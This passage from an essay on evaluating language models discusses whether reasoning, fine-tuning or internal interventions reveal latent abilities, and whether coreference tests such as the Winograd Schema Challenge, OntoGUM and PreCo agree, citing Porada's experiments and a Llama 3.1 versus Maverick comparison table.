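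If a model has the ability but doesn't use it, changing how it answers should improve its results without any new training. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before answering raised its consistency on the reformulated logic questions from 60.3% to 85.4%, which is evidence that the ability was present but unused. This isn't conclusive, because reasoning also lets a model work out things it hadn't represented before. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% with reasoning, but most of its remaining inconsistency came from questions with quantifiers such as "all" and "some", and it reached 97.7% when those questions were excluded.

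Testing a model after further training is less conclusive. Porada (2025) explains in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* that some researchers treat a model's score after fine-tuning as an upper limit on what it represents. Failure after fine-tuning suggests that the model is missing something, but success may only mean that the fine-tuning supplied it.

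In Porada's experiments, extra information about events helped a model only when the method forced its scores to depend on that information. RoBERTa learned to separate plausible events from implausible ones, but could rate "a person breathing" as likely and "a dentist breathing" as unlikely. Porada then gave it the broader categories that each noun belongs to. The model attended to the categories, yet its average ROC-AUC against human judgments was 0.65, compared with 0.66 without them. When Porada instead scored each event at every level of category and took the highest score, the average rose to 0.70.

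A more direct test would change the internal signal and check whether the answer changes. If a researcher reversed the part of a model's activity that marks the director as the one dismissed, and the answer changed to "the committee", the model must have been using that signal. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably wasn't using it. The distinction matters for fixing wrong answers, because a better prompt can help only with an ability the model already has.

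### Do different tests of one ability agree?

Even if each item in a test is sound, the test may not measure what its name suggests. Porada applies several of the checks social scientists use for this problem to language models. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (*convergent validity*), and a score should not depend on some unrelated skill (*discriminant validity*). Researchers should also agree on what the ability is.

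Porada studies *coreference*, which occurs when two expressions refer to the same thing. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test of coreference, uses pairs such as "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset" and "Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset". Changing the event word changes who "he" is, so the test seems to require knowledge of events. Its designers also meant it to be hard, so one might assume that a model that passes can handle ordinary pronouns.

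Porada compared Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with 32 worked examples in the prompt, against Maverick, a system built specifically for coreference. The table shows the percentage of pronouns each resolved correctly when choosing between two candidates.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 82 | 71 |
| OntoGUM (natural text) | 84 | 90 |
| PreCo (natural text) | 88 | 94 |

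Llama did better than the other system on the Winograd sentences, supposedly the harder test, but worse on natural text. Memorization may have helped it, since by one estimate as many as 30% of the Winograd items may appear in the training data of Llama and similar models. But the results also suggest that the two tests require partly different skills. Gender, number and the topic of the text often help show what an ordinary pronoun refers to, whereas Winograd sentences are deliberately written so that these clues don't help.

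Definitions also differ between datasets. PreCo treats two general mentions of "trees" as referring to the same thing, but OntoNotes, which Maverick was trained on, usually doesn't. On PreCo's general mentions, another coreference system scored 70.5 F1 when trained on PreCo and 12.0 when trained on OntoNotes. Many of the answers counted as errors for the OntoNotes version were probably correct under OntoNotes' rules. The different definitions can't fully explain the reversal in the table, because Maverick beat Llama on PreCo despite being trained on OntoNotes.

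A model's score on a test of event understanding can depend on other things. Scores on timelines depended partly on whether a model could count the columns of a grid, and yes-or-no scores can depend on a bias towards one answer. Tests may also disagree about which models are better. Rankings of models by their reliance on shortcuts agreed with the results of some out-of-domain tests but hardly at all with those of another. Role swaps, unfinished actions and reversed stories each test an ability needed to understand events, but a model could be good at one and bad at another. Running the same models on all three would show whether the models rank in a similar order on each. If they don't, a single score for "event understanding" would combine several abilities, and success with role swaps would be little reason to trust a model's account of what caused what.
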